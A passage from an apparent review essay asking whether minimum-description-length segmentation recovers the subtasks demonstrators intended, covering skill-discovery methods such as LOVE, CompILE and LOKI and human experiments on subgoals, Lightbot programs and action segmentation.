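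The demonstrations were also unusually easy to divide. The search program took shortest routes and made no mistakes, and in this grid each trip ends with the pick-up action, which occurs only then. Anyone who knew this could cut after every pick-up and score a perfect 1. LOVE found the pattern without being given it, which the likelihood methods failed to do. However, few subtasks in a kitchen end with an action that occurs only at the end of a subtask.

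The score could also be the same for a demonstrator without subgoals. One program might search for the shortest route to the next object, so that getting each object is a step in its plan. Another might search for the shortest sequence of actions that completes the whole list, with no such step. If the grid holds only one object of each listed type, the shortest route through all three consists of the shortest routes between them, because the order is fixed. Apart from ties between equally short routes, the two programs would then produce identical recordings, and LOVE would cut them in the same places.

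Skills with poor boundaries can still speed up learning, so faster learning is weak evidence of correct boundaries, especially on short tasks. DDO's longer skills tended to move toward objects but stopped at seemingly random places. Even so, they helped a new agent learn three-object tasks about as fast as LOVE's skills did. When five-object tasks gave a reward for each object, agents with DDO's skills needed more than eight times as many steps as agents with LOVE's. When they gave a single reward at the end, only agents with LOVE's skills did well.

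### When the number of subtasks is given

Kipf and colleagues introduced the grid with CompILE in 2018. They gave the model the number of subtasks in each demonstration. With this information, CompILE reliably found the boundaries when the subtasks were to pick up objects. It also found them on lists of five objects after training on lists of three.

In a second version of the task, the agent only had to visit objects, so the boundaries could be ambiguous. An agent walking to a tree may cross another object by accident, and the recording looks the same as if it had meant to visit both. The list used to generate the demonstration specifies which visits were intended, but a method given only the recording cannot use that list.

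Kipf and colleagues also tested a simulated arm with two joints that had to touch three coloured spheres in a listed order. A handwritten controller produced the demonstrations. The next table gives F1 for exact matches and for cuts within one time step of the boundary. The baseline network predicts the next action and places a cut wherever it gave the actual action a low probability.

| Method | F1, exact | F1, within one step |
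|---|---|---|
| Cuts at improbable actions | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| CompILE, three segments (correct) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| CompILE, four segments | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CompILE, five segments | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CompILE, subtask names given in training | 0.997 | 0.998 |

A model allowed five segments can make two unnecessary cuts. If it still found both true boundaries, its F1 would be at least 0.67, so the drop to 0.47 means that it also missed some of them. A training setting had about as large an effect. CompILE replaces its yes-or-no choices with gradual ones during training, and making these closer to yes-or-no reduced the exact F1 from 0.74 to 0.50 on the same task and demonstrations.

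The last row of the table helps to explain the failures. That model was trained with the names of the subtasks but not the cut points, and it received no names during the test. Its almost perfect score means that the recordings contained enough information to place the boundaries and that the network could use it. Nothing in the unsupervised version favored this division over others that also predicted the actions well.

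LOVE removed the need to specify the number of subtasks, but it could not be compared directly with the older CompILE because CompILE's code was unavailable. In the Minecraft tests described earlier, both CompILE and the newer grammar-based HiSD had low overlap with the reference, so the high scores on small grids have not yet been repeated on long, untidy recordings.

### Correct cuts, different skills

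A method can place every boundary correctly and still group the segments differently from the way the task's designer did. The grid tasks list objects by type, such as a tree or a diamond. Kipf and colleagues found that CompILE's skills mostly corresponded to locations rather than object types. Jiang and colleagues found the same for LOVE, whose skills picked up every type of object about equally often. One LOVE skill mostly fetched objects above the agent, while some others moved in any direction.

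Code length may explain why LOVE learned skills based on location rather than object type. The ten types are equally common, so naming the type of the next object takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. LOVE used only seven of its ten available skills, and naming one of seven takes at most 2.8 bits. If both sets of skills reproduce the actions equally well, the set based on location gives the shorter description.

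A person given the list would presumably think "now the tree" rather than "now the object above me". Boundary F1 doesn't detect this mismatch because it compares only the positions of the cuts. The mismatch matters in practice because a skill for fetching trees still works when the tree is somewhere else.

### Counting the skills

In the message-repeating task described earlier, Villecroze and colleagues found about as many skills as they expected, but the number they expected is the number a model without memory needs. An agent that can remember the message needs only one rule, to repeat it, and a person would probably describe the task that way. The test confirms that the counting procedure works for this kind of model, but it does not show how many parts a demonstrator would see in the task.

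The researchers also used Atari games, where a trained game-playing program supplied the demonstrations and nobody knows the correct number of skills. They measured the rewards of new agents that could use the skills alongside ordinary moves. On all but two games, letting the model choose the number of skills worked as well as trying many fixed numbers and keeping the best. The chosen number was usually close to the smallest one that gave the best reward. That number suits learning the game, but the program that supplied the demonstrations may not have divided the game into subtasks at all.

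### Recordings of people

In 2014, Fox and colleagues tested their beta-process model on six motion-capture recordings of two people exercising. Annotators had marked 12 kinds of exercise, including squats, jogging and side bends. The researchers matched the model's skills to the exercise names so as to minimise disagreements, then calculated the normalised Hamming distance, the share of time steps where the model and the annotators disagreed.

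The best segmentations disagreed with the annotators on nearly 20 per cent of the time steps. Simpler models did worse however many skills the researchers gave them. Part of the advantage came from letting each recording use only some of the skills, whereas the simpler models assumed that everyone does every exercise.

An older search procedure found less probable explanations. These also agreed less with the annotators, because they assigned several skills to the same exercise. But the annotators' segmentation was not the most probable one. When Fox and colleagues started the search from the human labels, it removed some exercises that occurred in only one recording and consistently relabelled side bends as twists. Restoring the removed exercises lowered the probability.

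The model could describe the recordings in fewer bits by treating side bends as twists. This is direct evidence that the shortest description can differ from the human division, and a better search would not remove the difference. Fox and colleagues conclude that the movement model needs improvement. The model assumes that an exercise follows the same linear rule in everyone who does it, and it sometimes split running into several skills when only part of the body moved in the same way.

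Exercise labels probably match people's intentions better than most annotations do, since someone doing side bends usually means to do side bends. But the annotators saw only the movements, so we can't learn from their labels whether a person thought of a squat as one action or as going down and then coming up, or thought of several exercises as a single routine.

Fox and colleagues also applied the model to 124 recordings and found 33 behaviours. They later added descriptive names to the examples they showed. Many of these groups look sensible, but the full set had no human segmentations, so nobody could calculate an error rate.

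Later work has added other kinds of help. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe LOKI, a method that uses a label for the overall task but none for the steps. They tested it on 71 successful demonstrations of three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Each task had four subtasks, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on the light and opening a cabinet.

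LOKI compares the tasks to find stretches specific to one task, such as moving the kettle, and stretches that several tasks share, such as opening the microwave. It then looks for finer boundaries where a second network suddenly becomes worse at reconstructing the movement. If the segments on both sides of one of these finer boundaries fall into the same cluster, LOKI removes it. Finally, it requires all demonstrations of a task to follow the same sequence of skills. LOKI does not minimise a total description length, so its results are weak evidence about whether compression finds the right parts.

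In plots of example demonstrations, the final cuts lie close to the reference boundaries. Zhu and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise when a skill should end, and report 93.7 per cent accuracy, allowing an error of four time steps. This accuracy is hard to interpret because only the last step of each segment is labelled as an ending in the training data. A classifier that rarely predicts an ending could be right most of the time and still miss many boundaries. Precision and recall would be more informative.

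An ordinary policy without skills predicted the recorded movements better than LOKI did, with a mean squared error of 2.09 compared with 6.94 for the better version of LOKI. Zhu and colleagues value the skills for being reusable and easy to interpret. If the demonstrators set out to do four named things in order, the reference subtasks should match their plans well. Requiring one common sequence suits such data, but it would hide differences between people who did the same task in different ways.

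### Robots and rooms

Some of the best-known work with nonparametric models aimed to get a robot to do a task. *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations* (Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, 2012) used the beta-process model to divide demonstrations for a PR2, a mobile robot with arms, and turned the segments into adaptable movements. The robot learned a task with several steps, which is good evidence that the segments were reusable. But a robot can perform a task well even if the model has split a single reach in two, so we can't infer from its success where the demonstrator would have put the boundaries.

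Niekum's research proposal from the same year, *Complex Task Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations*, treated intention as a separate problem. The model would first divide the demonstrations into skills. A later step would infer what the user intended with each skill, so that the robot could improve that skill through practice. Users would also be able to correct the robot without knowing how it represented the task.

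Ranchod and colleagues combined the two steps in 2015 by assuming that the demonstrator pursues a hidden reward in each segment. A 2020 follow-up, *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, tested this approach in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, and the learned skills ended near the hallways.

The hallways look like subgoals that a person might name, but they can stand out in the recordings even if the agent never had them as goals, because every route between rooms goes through one. The demonstrations came from Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. A basic Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate and has no list of places to reach on the way.

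## Do people plan with the decompositions that have the shortest description?

A person crossing four rooms may well think of the doorways one at a time, unlike a Q-learning agent. If people tend to choose subtasks that make their behaviour short to describe, compression could recover the intended subtasks because the demonstrator and the algorithm would be minimising roughly the same thing. Psychologists have tested this idea on people learning their way around a network and on people writing small programs.

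### Why compact subtasks make solutions easier to find

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) began with a simulated agent that learned to cross a set of connected rooms. It learned much faster when given solutions to the subtasks of reaching each doorway. When given solutions for reaching certain corners instead, it learned more slowly than an agent with no subtasks. The researchers therefore looked for a way to identify the best subtasks for a given set of tasks.

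They score each possible inventory of subtasks by its model evidence, another name for the marginal likelihood. The data are the best solutions to all the tasks, and

P(solutions | hierarchy) = Σ P(solutions | policy) × P(policy | hierarchy),

where the sum runs over every policy that the hierarchy allows. All policies start out equally probable, and each one either reproduces the solutions or doesn't. The evidence is therefore the share of policies that reproduce them. Every choice that the solutions settle divides this share by the number of alternatives, so a choice among three moves adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the code length.

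Suppose that ten tasks all lead through the same four locations, each with three possible moves. Without subtasks, the agent has to get 40 separate choices right, which takes 63.4 bits. With a subtask for crossing this stretch, the agent specifies the four moves only once, which takes 6.3 bits. Each task then needs one choice at the entrance, among the three moves and the subtask. That takes 2 bits per task, so the total falls to 26.3 bits. If only one task used the stretch, however, the subtask would raise the total from 6.3 bits to 8.3. A subtask also adds 0.42 bits to any choice where it is available but useless, which helps explain why the corner subtasks did harm.

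The same numbers measure how long it takes to find a solution by guessing. An agent that draws complete policies at random needs 1/p attempts on average to find a policy that has probability p. Guessing the way across the stretch takes 81 attempts. Without the subtask, the agent must do this for all ten tasks, but with it, the agent does this once and then needs 4 attempts for each task. The product of these attempt counts is 1 divided by the evidence, and its logarithm is the code length. For a given number of policies, the shortest code therefore gives the lowest geometric mean of attempts. In the example, the subtask lowers the geometric mean from 81 to about 5.

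The result does not hold for the ordinary average. Two tasks that take 2 and 200 attempts have a geometric mean of 20, while two that take 20 and 30 have a geometric mean of 24.5. The first pair has the shorter code, although it takes about four times as many attempts in total. So the theorem links short descriptions to easy planning only for a particular kind of search and average, and people do not necessarily use either.

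In the rooms, the division with the highest evidence has its boundaries at the doorways. The geometric mean ranged from 685 to 65,947 attempts across the four divisions that Solway and colleagues compared. They also analysed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three posts and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Its best division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

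For some networks, though, the best division depended on which of several equally short routes were in the data. In the rooms, a single location near the middle of one room sometimes became its own region. Solway and colleagues traced this to routes that happened to run through the same few connections. They avoided it by selecting routes whose traffic closely matched the average over all shortest routes. Someone analysing real demonstrations can't choose the routes this way, so a demonstrator's arbitrary habits could add similar boundaries.

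### Four experiments with bottlenecks

To find out whether people discover these divisions, Solway and colleagues had 40 participants learn a town of ten locations. Participants spent 40 or 55 minutes learning each location's three neighbors, but never saw a map. They then heard that they would make deliveries between random locations, and chose where to put a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere.

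The town consisted of two halves joined by a single link, and the theory predicts that people will choose the two locations at the ends of that link. After adjustment for chance, participants chose these two 4.4 times as often as the others. Every location had three neighbours and appeared about equally often in training, so participants must have worked out something about the overall layout.

However, a good bus stop need not be a subgoal. It is close to many destinations, so someone who never plans in stages could still see its value. In the 2023 study of 806 participants described earlier, answers to a similar question about teleportation agreed only moderately with the subgoals that people named.

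The next two experiments left out the bus stop and used a town of 19 locations with a single location as its bottleneck. This time participants saw a map at intervals. In one experiment, ten participants had to click on locations along the shortest route between two places, in any order, and they tended to click on the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 participants judged whether a route from A to B would pass through C. They gave correct answers faster when C was the bottleneck than when C was next to the bottleneck, whether the answer was yes or no.

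These results suggest that participants thought about the halves of the town before the individual steps. But the bottleneck lies on every route between the halves, so it is also the safest answer for anyone asked to name a place on the way. Participants could have named it quickly and confidently without planning to reach it.

In the last experiment, thirty-five participants solved Tower of Hanoi problems, including one with two equally short solutions. One solution crosses a single boundary between regions and the other crosses two. Seventeen participants mostly took the first and seven mostly took the second. If participants had no preference, a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Crossing a boundary means moving the largest disk, so a reluctance to move that disk would produce the same preference.

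Solway and colleagues mention that learning to predict what comes next may be enough to reveal the bottlenecks. They do not suggest that people calculate model evidence, which would require knowing all the solutions in advance.

### Networks on which the theories disagree

A town with two halves joined by one link is a poor test of theories of subgoals, because nearly every theory predicts that people will choose the link as a subgoal. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* makes this objection to the earlier experiments and proposes a rival theory, in which people choose subgoals that let them plan with little computation.

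For a person at location s who considers the subgoal z, the theory calculates the expected value of

−(number of steps to z) − (time spent searching for the route).

It adds these values along the best sequence of subgoals for each trip and averages over all trips. The search time depends on how the person searches. Iterative deepening, for example, tries all routes of one step, then all routes of two steps, and so on. With three moves at each location, there are 729 routes of six steps but only 27 of three steps, so a person who plans first to a halfway point and then onward has about 54 routes to consider.

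This saving appears even if the person makes the trip only once. In the coding example above, a subtask used in only one task made the description longer. The two theories therefore differ on one-off subgoals, which are common in everyday plans. Someone who stops to find a recipe book before cooking may do so only once and still think of it as a separate step.

The researchers generated all 11,117 connected networks of eight locations and compared the theories' predictions for each to find where they differed. They then drew 30 networks at random from the 1,676 that suited an experiment. Each participant learned one network, with its locations arranged in a circle at random so that distance on the screen gave no clue. The program inserted one-step trips to less-visited places between the longer trips, because otherwise the places participants had visited most would also have been the ones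 predicted by the planning theory.

The table shows how well several measures predicted the answers to the three questions about subgoals. Each number is twice the gain in log likelihood over random choice, so higher is better. (Participants answered the teleportation question only once, which is why its numbers are so much smaller.)

| Measure | Named subgoal | Place along the way | Teleportation |
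|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Solway's criterion | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Participant's own visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Planning cost with iterative deepening predicted all three kinds of answer better than Solway's criterion did. The researchers had preregistered this comparison, so they didn't pick the most successful search method after seeing the data. The choice of search method matters a great deal, since planning cost with a random walk did far worse than Solway's criterion. The measures ranked similarly at predicting which of several equally short routes participants had taken, with betweenness centrality first and iterative deepening second.

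Part of the disadvantage of Solway's criterion may come from how the researchers turned it into predictions. The criterion divides a network into regions, but the questions asked for a single location. The researchers used only the best division, ignoring any whose code was slightly longer, and gave equal weight to every location on a boundary. If one location joins two halves of a network, its neighbours across the boundary therefore get as much weight as it does. A version that averaged over good divisions might do better, but these results can't establish whether it would remove the disadvantage.

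Betweenness centrality, the most successful measure, is the share of shortest routes that pass through a location, averaged over all pairs of start and destination. If a demonstrator made every possible trip equally often and always took a shortest route, the locations that appeared in the most recordings would be those with the highest betweenness. Simply counting appearances would then predict people's subgoals better than the shortest code does. The participants' own visit counts predicted subgoals less well, but the one-step trips were designed to distort those counts.

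The study relies on what people reported, and a message during the trips suggested that setting subgoals might help. The message probably affected whether people set subgoals more than which ones they chose. On the evidence so far, people's subgoals in such networks are fairly similar to the subtasks that give the shortest description, but other measures match them better.

### Programs that show the plan

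Routes show little about how a person groups the steps, but in Lightbot, the robot-programming game introduced earlier, participants write the grouping down. The robot can walk, jump, turn left or right, and switch on a light. A program can also call up to four subroutines, whose instructions count towards the program's length.

Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, used puzzles in which the shortest program does not produce the shortest series of actions. In one puzzle, a robot can finish in 46 actions, which can be written with subroutines as a program of 29 instructions. Another route takes 87 actions but can be written in only 22 instructions.

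The 164 participants had little or no programming experience, and each worked under one of four conditions. Two conditions allowed subroutines and two did not. In each pair, one group earned more for shorter solutions and the other earned a fixed bonus for any solution.

Participants with subroutines wrote shorter programs than those without, but their programs made the robot take more actions. This was true even in the fixed-bonus group, which saw no counter of program length and wasn't told to keep programs short. Paying participants for short programs made both differences larger. People therefore accept extra actions in exchange for a shorter description even when nobody pays them to, although a short program also takes less dragging and dropping to write.

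The groups without subroutines had to list every action, so regular patterns saved them no work. Even so, on two of the three puzzles, the group with the fixed bonus produced more compressible series of actions than the group paid for taking few actions. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that regular plans are easier to keep in mind.

That is plausible, but there is a more mundane explanation. By design, the shortest series of actions in these puzzles hardly compresses. Participants with less reason to avoid detours would take longer routes, which may well compress better even if nobody is looking for a pattern. Across all six puzzles, 55 per cent of the fixed-bonus group's solutions were still the shortest possible.

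### Popular programs and short programs

Correa and colleagues then asked which of the many possible programs people write. The 1,668 programs mentioned earlier came from 171 participants, who each had ten puzzles and could earn up to 40 cents per puzzle.

People don't seem to simply minimise the number of instructions, because programs of equal length can differ greatly in popularity. In one puzzle, 59 people wrote a program of 13 instructions that used the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" three times. Only one person wrote another program of the same length, which used its subroutine twice. The popular program also took more actions to finish, 18 rather than 15.

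Correa and colleagues explain such choices with a prior that favours reuse. It generates a program one instruction at a time:

1. With some fixed probability, the instruction is a call to a subroutine. Otherwise it is one of the five actions, all equally likely.
2. For a call, the Dirichlet process reuse rule chooses between the existing subroutines and a new one, which the program must then define.
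3. After each instruction, the current routine ends with another fixed probability.

To illustrate the prior, they set α to 1, the probability of a call to 1/2 and the probability of ending to 1/10. Each action then has probability 1/10 and takes 3.32 bits. The popular program has ten actions, which take 33.2 bits. Its three calls take 4.6 bits and the decisions about when to end take 8.3, for a total of 46.1 bits. The unpopular program has eleven actions and two calls and takes 47.9 bits, so the prior makes the popular program 3.3 times as probable.

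The next table gives the same information for the three puzzles that Correa and colleagues discuss in most detail. The last two columns are calculated from their descriptions of the programs. One column adds an end marker for the main program and each subroutine, as in the description language of the XY example. The other gives the code length under the reuse prior with the illustrative settings.

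| Puzzle | People | Actions | Instructions | Instructions and end markers | Bits under the reuse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 46.1 |
| First | 1 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 47.9 |
| Second | 50 | 22 | 15 | 17 | 53.1 |
| Second | 3 | 22 | 15 | 18 | 56.9 |
| Second | 3 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 65.2 |
| Third | 19 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 50.6 |
| Third | 3 | 20 | 15 | 18 | 54.1 |

The third puzzle is the clearest evidence against counting instructions. Nineteen people wrote the longer program and three wrote the shorter one, although the longer one earned less and both produced the same actions. The shorter program saves an instruction by adding a second subroutine, which most people apparently didn't think was worthwhile.

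But the contradiction depends on assuming that the second subroutine's boundary adds nothing to the program's length. With end markers, the two programs have the same length, and the most popular program for the second puzzle becomes the shortest. This small change to the description language leaves two ties, but no case in which most people chose the longer description.

People also passed up chances to reuse a subroutine. In another puzzle, ten participants wrote a 13-instruction program that called a three-instruction subroutine three times and took 16 actions. A fourth call would have shortened the program to 12 instructions but added one action, and nobody wrote that version. The reuse prior, like the instruction count, gives that version the higher probability. Here people preferred the more direct route, whereas in Sanborn and colleagues' puzzles they accepted long detours for much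 shorter programs. People evidently weigh both program length and the number of actions, and the balance depends on how much there is to gain.

### Comparing the priors on all the programs

Results from individual puzzles can be misleading, so Correa and colleagues fitted each prior to the whole collection. They compared the priors by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. The BIC is −2 log L + k log n, where L is the likelihood, k the number of fitted settings and n the number of programs. Half of this is −log L + (k/2) log n, which has the form of the approximate code length given earlier for a family with k parameters, so the researchers were themselves using a description length to compare theories of planning.

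The right-hand column of the table is their check on the rewriting described earlier, and uses the programs as participants wrote them.

| Prior | BIC, after rewriting | BIC, original programs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 | 43,421 |
| Number of instructions | 33,582 | 36,869 |
| Number of actions | 31,769 | 33,337 |
| Instructions and actions | 30,549 | 33,043 |
| Reuse | 26,987 | 31,436 |
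| Reuse and actions | 25,680 | 29,840 |

After rewriting, the reuse prior makes the program that a participant wrote about seven times as probable as the instruction count does, taking the geometric mean over all the programs. The number of actions also predicts people's choices better than the number of instructions does, even though participants earned their bonus for using few instructions. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may first find a short route and then compress it. If so, the subroutines would describe an existing plan, and the participant might never have used them to find the route. The finished programs don't show whether the route or the subroutines came first.

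People were paid for writing short programs, which should have made the instruction count a better predictor of what they wrote, so its poor performance is stronger evidence against it. The evidence for a special preference for reuse is weaker, because the screen offered empty subroutines to fill and the tutorial gave examples of their use. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that this could have encouraged people to reuse subroutines even when doing so made their programs longer.

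The rewriting also affects how to interpret the reuse prior. Besides removing subroutines called only once, it used existing ones wherever they fitted. On the rewritten programs, the best value of α was 4.23. After one call to a subroutine, the chance that the next call goes to the same one is then 1/(1 + 4.23), or 19 per cent. On the original programs, the best value was 68.12, which lowers the chance to 1.4 per cent. The reuse prior still performs best, and each use of a subroutine still raises its probability relative to the others. But a strong preference for reuse can't be the main reason for the prior's success when nearly every early call is expected to define a new subroutine.

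The reuse prior probably succeeds partly because it can assign different numbers of bits to actions, calls and new definitions, whereas the instruction count weights everything equally. With the settings that best fit the rewritten programs, an action takes 2.5 bits, the second call to a subroutine 5.4 and the third 4.7. The third call takes fewer bits than the second, as the reuse rule requires, but still nearly twice as many as an action.

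The fitted settings reverse which program is shorter on the first puzzle. The program that 59 people wrote now takes 2.2 bits more than the one that a single person wrote. The combined prior, which has the best BIC of all, also penalises the popular program's three extra actions and makes it only about an eighth as probable as the other. The best model therefore predicts the wrong program for the puzzle where people's choices were most lopsided. The third puzzle is safer evidence for the reuse prior, because its more popular program is still the more probable at the fitted settings.

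A useful test would be a prior that has separate penalties for actions, calls and definitions but no reuse rule. If it did nearly as well, the data would mainly show that people find subroutines effortful to define and call. If it did much worse, the case that people prefer familiar subroutines would be stronger.

### Instruction counting is one code among many

Correa and colleagues call the instruction count the MDL prior and conclude that people prefer reuse beyond what MDL predicts. That conclusion is right if MDL means counting instructions. But in the wider sense of MDL, the reuse prior also defines a description length, because every probability distribution has a matching code. The 46.1 and 47.9 bits in the first puzzle are lengths in the code for the reuse prior.

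The experiment therefore counts against one description language but doesn't refute the idea that people choose compact plans. Correa and colleagues offer one possible rationale for a preference for reuse, citing earlier theoretical work in which a Dirichlet process closely approximates an information cost.

Under this defence, no result of the comparison could have counted against MDL in general, because every prior in the comparison can be read as a code length. Even the number of actions becomes a code length if one gives each program a probability proportional to exp(−actions). MDL predicts nothing about people until someone fixes the language, and its predictions then depend mostly on that choice. For the third puzzle, of three reasonable ways of counting, one puts the shorter program ahead, one makes the two equal, and one puts the longer program ahead.

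A method that recovers people's plans from demonstrations would need a language that matches how people plan, and researchers can estimate that language only from cases where they already know the plans. Correa and colleagues estimated one from Lightbot programs. Their fitted parameters may not apply to a kitchen or a robot arm, where people don't write their plans down and where practice could make a routine add little to a plan's description length after a few uses. The study also can't establish that the written programs match the participants' internal plans, since participants solved each puzzle once and never carried out the actions themselves.

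There is some evidence that popular programs are easier to plan. Participants who wrote them finished sooner and ran fewer tests, after controlling for the number of instructions and actions. A demonstrator may prefer a decomposition because it is easier to plan, but code length reflects this only if the code happens to give easier decompositions shorter descriptions.

Even with a well-chosen prior, someone who guessed the most probable program would often be wrong about how a particular person had divided the task. For the puzzle with the most agreement, participants wrote 32 different programs, and 35 per cent wrote the most common one. For the puzzle with the least agreement, they wrote 125, and 5 per cent wrote the most common one. Under the best prior in the table, the program a participant wrote had a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200, compared with 1 in 450,000 under random choice.

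## Do observers find the intended parts of an action from statistical regularity alone?

People who watch someone do an unfamiliar job face much the same problem as a segmentation algorithm, because the movement they see is continuous and unlabeled, but they divide it readily. *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work in which adults pressed a key each time a meaningful unit of everyday activity ended. The adults largely agreed on the boundaries, which corresponded to the actor's goals. If observers do this just by noticing which movements regularly occur together, then regularity is a good guide to intention, which would support using compression to look for intended subtasks.

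Everyday action can't settle the question, because its intended parts are usually statistically regular too. People reach before they grasp because they want the object, so the two movements share a goal and also predict each other. Monroy and Wagner, in *Finding Structure in Modern Dance*, give the example of making a bed. An observer may know the chore, have a name for it, have done it many times, see the person's goal, and notice repeated movements around the same object. These clues all suggest roughly the same boundaries between the parts.

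Infants lack most of this knowledge. Levine, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Finding events in a continuous world*, argue that infants can start by learning statistical patterns, which let them predict actions without knowing what the actions are for. To test whether regularity alone is enough, researchers need sequences in which it is the only clue.

### Actions assembled at random

In *Segmenting dynamic human action via statistical structure* (Baldwin, Andersson and colleagues, 2008), adults watched a film that strung together 12 short motions with an object, such as drinking, poking and rattling. The researchers had arbitrarily grouped the motions into four "actions" of three motions each, and the film showed these actions in random order. Within an action, each motion was always followed by the same next one, but the last motion could be followed by any of several. This account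 of the design comes from Meyer and Baldwin's *Statistical learning of action* (2011).

Viewers then compared pairs of clips. One showed an action, such as stack–poke–drink, and the other a part-action, which joined the end of one action to the beginning of another. Viewers tended to find the actions more familiar, even though stacking, poking and drinking in that order serves no obvious purpose. Adults can therefore learn groups of motions without recognising a goal behind them.

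But the actions had also appeared more often than the part-actions, so viewers might simply have remembered the more common sequences. Meyer and Baldwin tested this by showing two of the four actions twice as often as the others, so that part-actions joining the two common actions appeared about as often as the rare actions. With frequency matched, 32 students chose the actions over the part-actions 57.8 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Another 32, who watched a longer film, chose them 47.3 per cent of the time. A third group could tell common actions from rare ones, choosing the common ones 62.1 per cent of the time. In a final experiment, the people who were best at recognising frequent sequences also learned which motions predicted each other, but most people apparently did not.

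A compression method would easily tell actions from part-actions in the matched sequences, because the four actions cover the entire film, while using a part-action as a unit breaks up two actions and leaves fragments to describe separately. The students' sense of familiarity was closer to the pair counts in byte-pair encoding than to a total description length.

### A model in which actions have effects

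Buchsbaum and colleagues added something that most real actions have, which is an effect on the world. They started from a model that Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson had built to divide speech into words, and replaced syllables with motions and words with actions. The model generates a sequence one action at a time:

1. It repeats an earlier action or invents a new one, using the Dirichlet process reuse rule.
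2. If the action is new, the model adds motions at random. After each one, the action ends with a fixed probability.
3. It makes each new action a cause with a small probability π.
4. An effect, such as a sound, follows a complete causal action with a high probability ω. Anywhere else, an effect occurs with only a very small probability ε.

Because of the fourth step, an effect is evidence that an action has just ended. The model infers the boundaries and the causes together, so a sequence is more plausible as an action if it regularly precedes a sound, and more plausible as a cause if it looks like an action.

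The first experiment used actions that produced no effects, and tested whether people can mark boundaries in a film like Baldwin and colleagues'. Forty-three students spent 23 minutes watching someone perform four actions on a bottle, each made of three motions. They then watched a new ten-minute film of the same actions and pressed a key at the end of each "natural and meaningful" unit. On average, 50.2 per cent of a student's presses were at the end of an action, compared with 33 per cent for random presses, and students marked 42.7 per cent of the boundaries. Twenty-one of the 43 did significantly better than chance.

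These averages correspond to a boundary F1 of about 0.46. Pressing equally often at random would give 0.31, but pressing after every motion would give 0.50. The students had a harder task than the model, which received a list of motions and did not have to press a key within about a second. The model never put a boundary in the wrong place, and with suitable settings it found all the correct boundaries.

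Pooling people's judgements gave a clearer result. In a second version, 36 people marked boundaries in the same film online. Buchsbaum and colleagues kept only the places that an unusually large number of people had marked. Of these, 77.4 per cent were true boundaries, but they covered only 42.3 per cent of all the true boundaries. When the researchers included only participants who had individually beaten chance, the figures rose to 91.4 and 62.5 per cent. Some of that improvement is automatic, because they used the true boundaries to select those participants.

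In the second experiment, 93 students watched the first kind of film and rated three-motion clips from 1 to 7. One group rated how familiar each clip was, and another rated how well its motions went together. A third group heard beforehand that some sequences made the bottle play a musical sound but that they would be watching with the sound off, and they rated how likely each clip was to produce the sound. On all three questions, the students rated the actions above the part-actions and above sequences that had never appeared. Each film's actions never appeared in the other film, and each of the eight sequences received higher ratings from students who had seen it as an action.

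Nobody had intended these groupings, because the actress had performed the 12 motions separately and the researchers had joined the clips with editing software. She had only the single motions in mind as parts, and a viewer who marked the end of every one would have scored no better than chance on precision. The viewers found real regularities and judged them meaningful and likely to have effects, though the actress had never planned them.

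The third experiment removed the regularities and added a sound. The films used only four motions, and all 24 ordered triplets of different motions appeared about equally often. One triplet always produced a sound. Among 95 students, those asked about causes rated that triplet almost 7 and the others a little below 2. Those asked how well the motions went together also rated it above the others, but those asked about familiarity did not. In a follow-up with 53 students, the last one or two motions of the triplet received much lower causal ratings than the whole triplet, so people had learned how long the causal sequence was. They gave equally high ratings to longer sequences that ended with the triplet, perhaps because those would also produce the sound.

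### When regularity and effects disagree

In the fourth experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues set the two clues against each other by adding a sound after one part-action in the films from the first experiment. In one film, twirl–feel–drink and blow–look–read were both actions, and the sound came after drink–blow–look, so it always occurred in the middle of an action.

The model's settings show how this changes the shortest description. The two actions followed each other in this order 30 times. One possibility is to keep the four original actions and treat the sounds as unexplained. Another is to cut the stretch into twirl–feel–drink–blow–look, which causes the sound, and a leftover read. With ε = 0.001 and ω = 0.99, the approximate code lengths are:

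| What the code describes | Original actions | New causal action |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the actions | 96 bits | 144 bits |
| Order in which they occur | 720 bits | 885 bits |
| The 30 sounds | 299 bits | under 1 bit |
| Total | 1,115 bits | 1,030 bits |

Without the sounds, the original actions have the shorter description by more than 200 bits. With them, the new causal action has the shorter description by about 85 bits, or slightly less after adding the few bits needed to mark it as a cause. The motions are the same in both cases, so the shortest segmentation depends on whether the recording includes their consequences. It also depends on the model's assumptions about causes. When Buchsbaum and colleagues made causes rarer and less reliable, the model kept the original actions more often.

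Of the 171 students who watched the film, 89 then rated how likely various three-motion clips were to produce the sound, and 82 rated how well the motions went together. If people divided the film by its regularities before looking for causes, the part-action before the sound should seem no more coherent than any other part-action. If they found causes without regard to the regularities, the original actions should seem no more causal than any other silent sequence.

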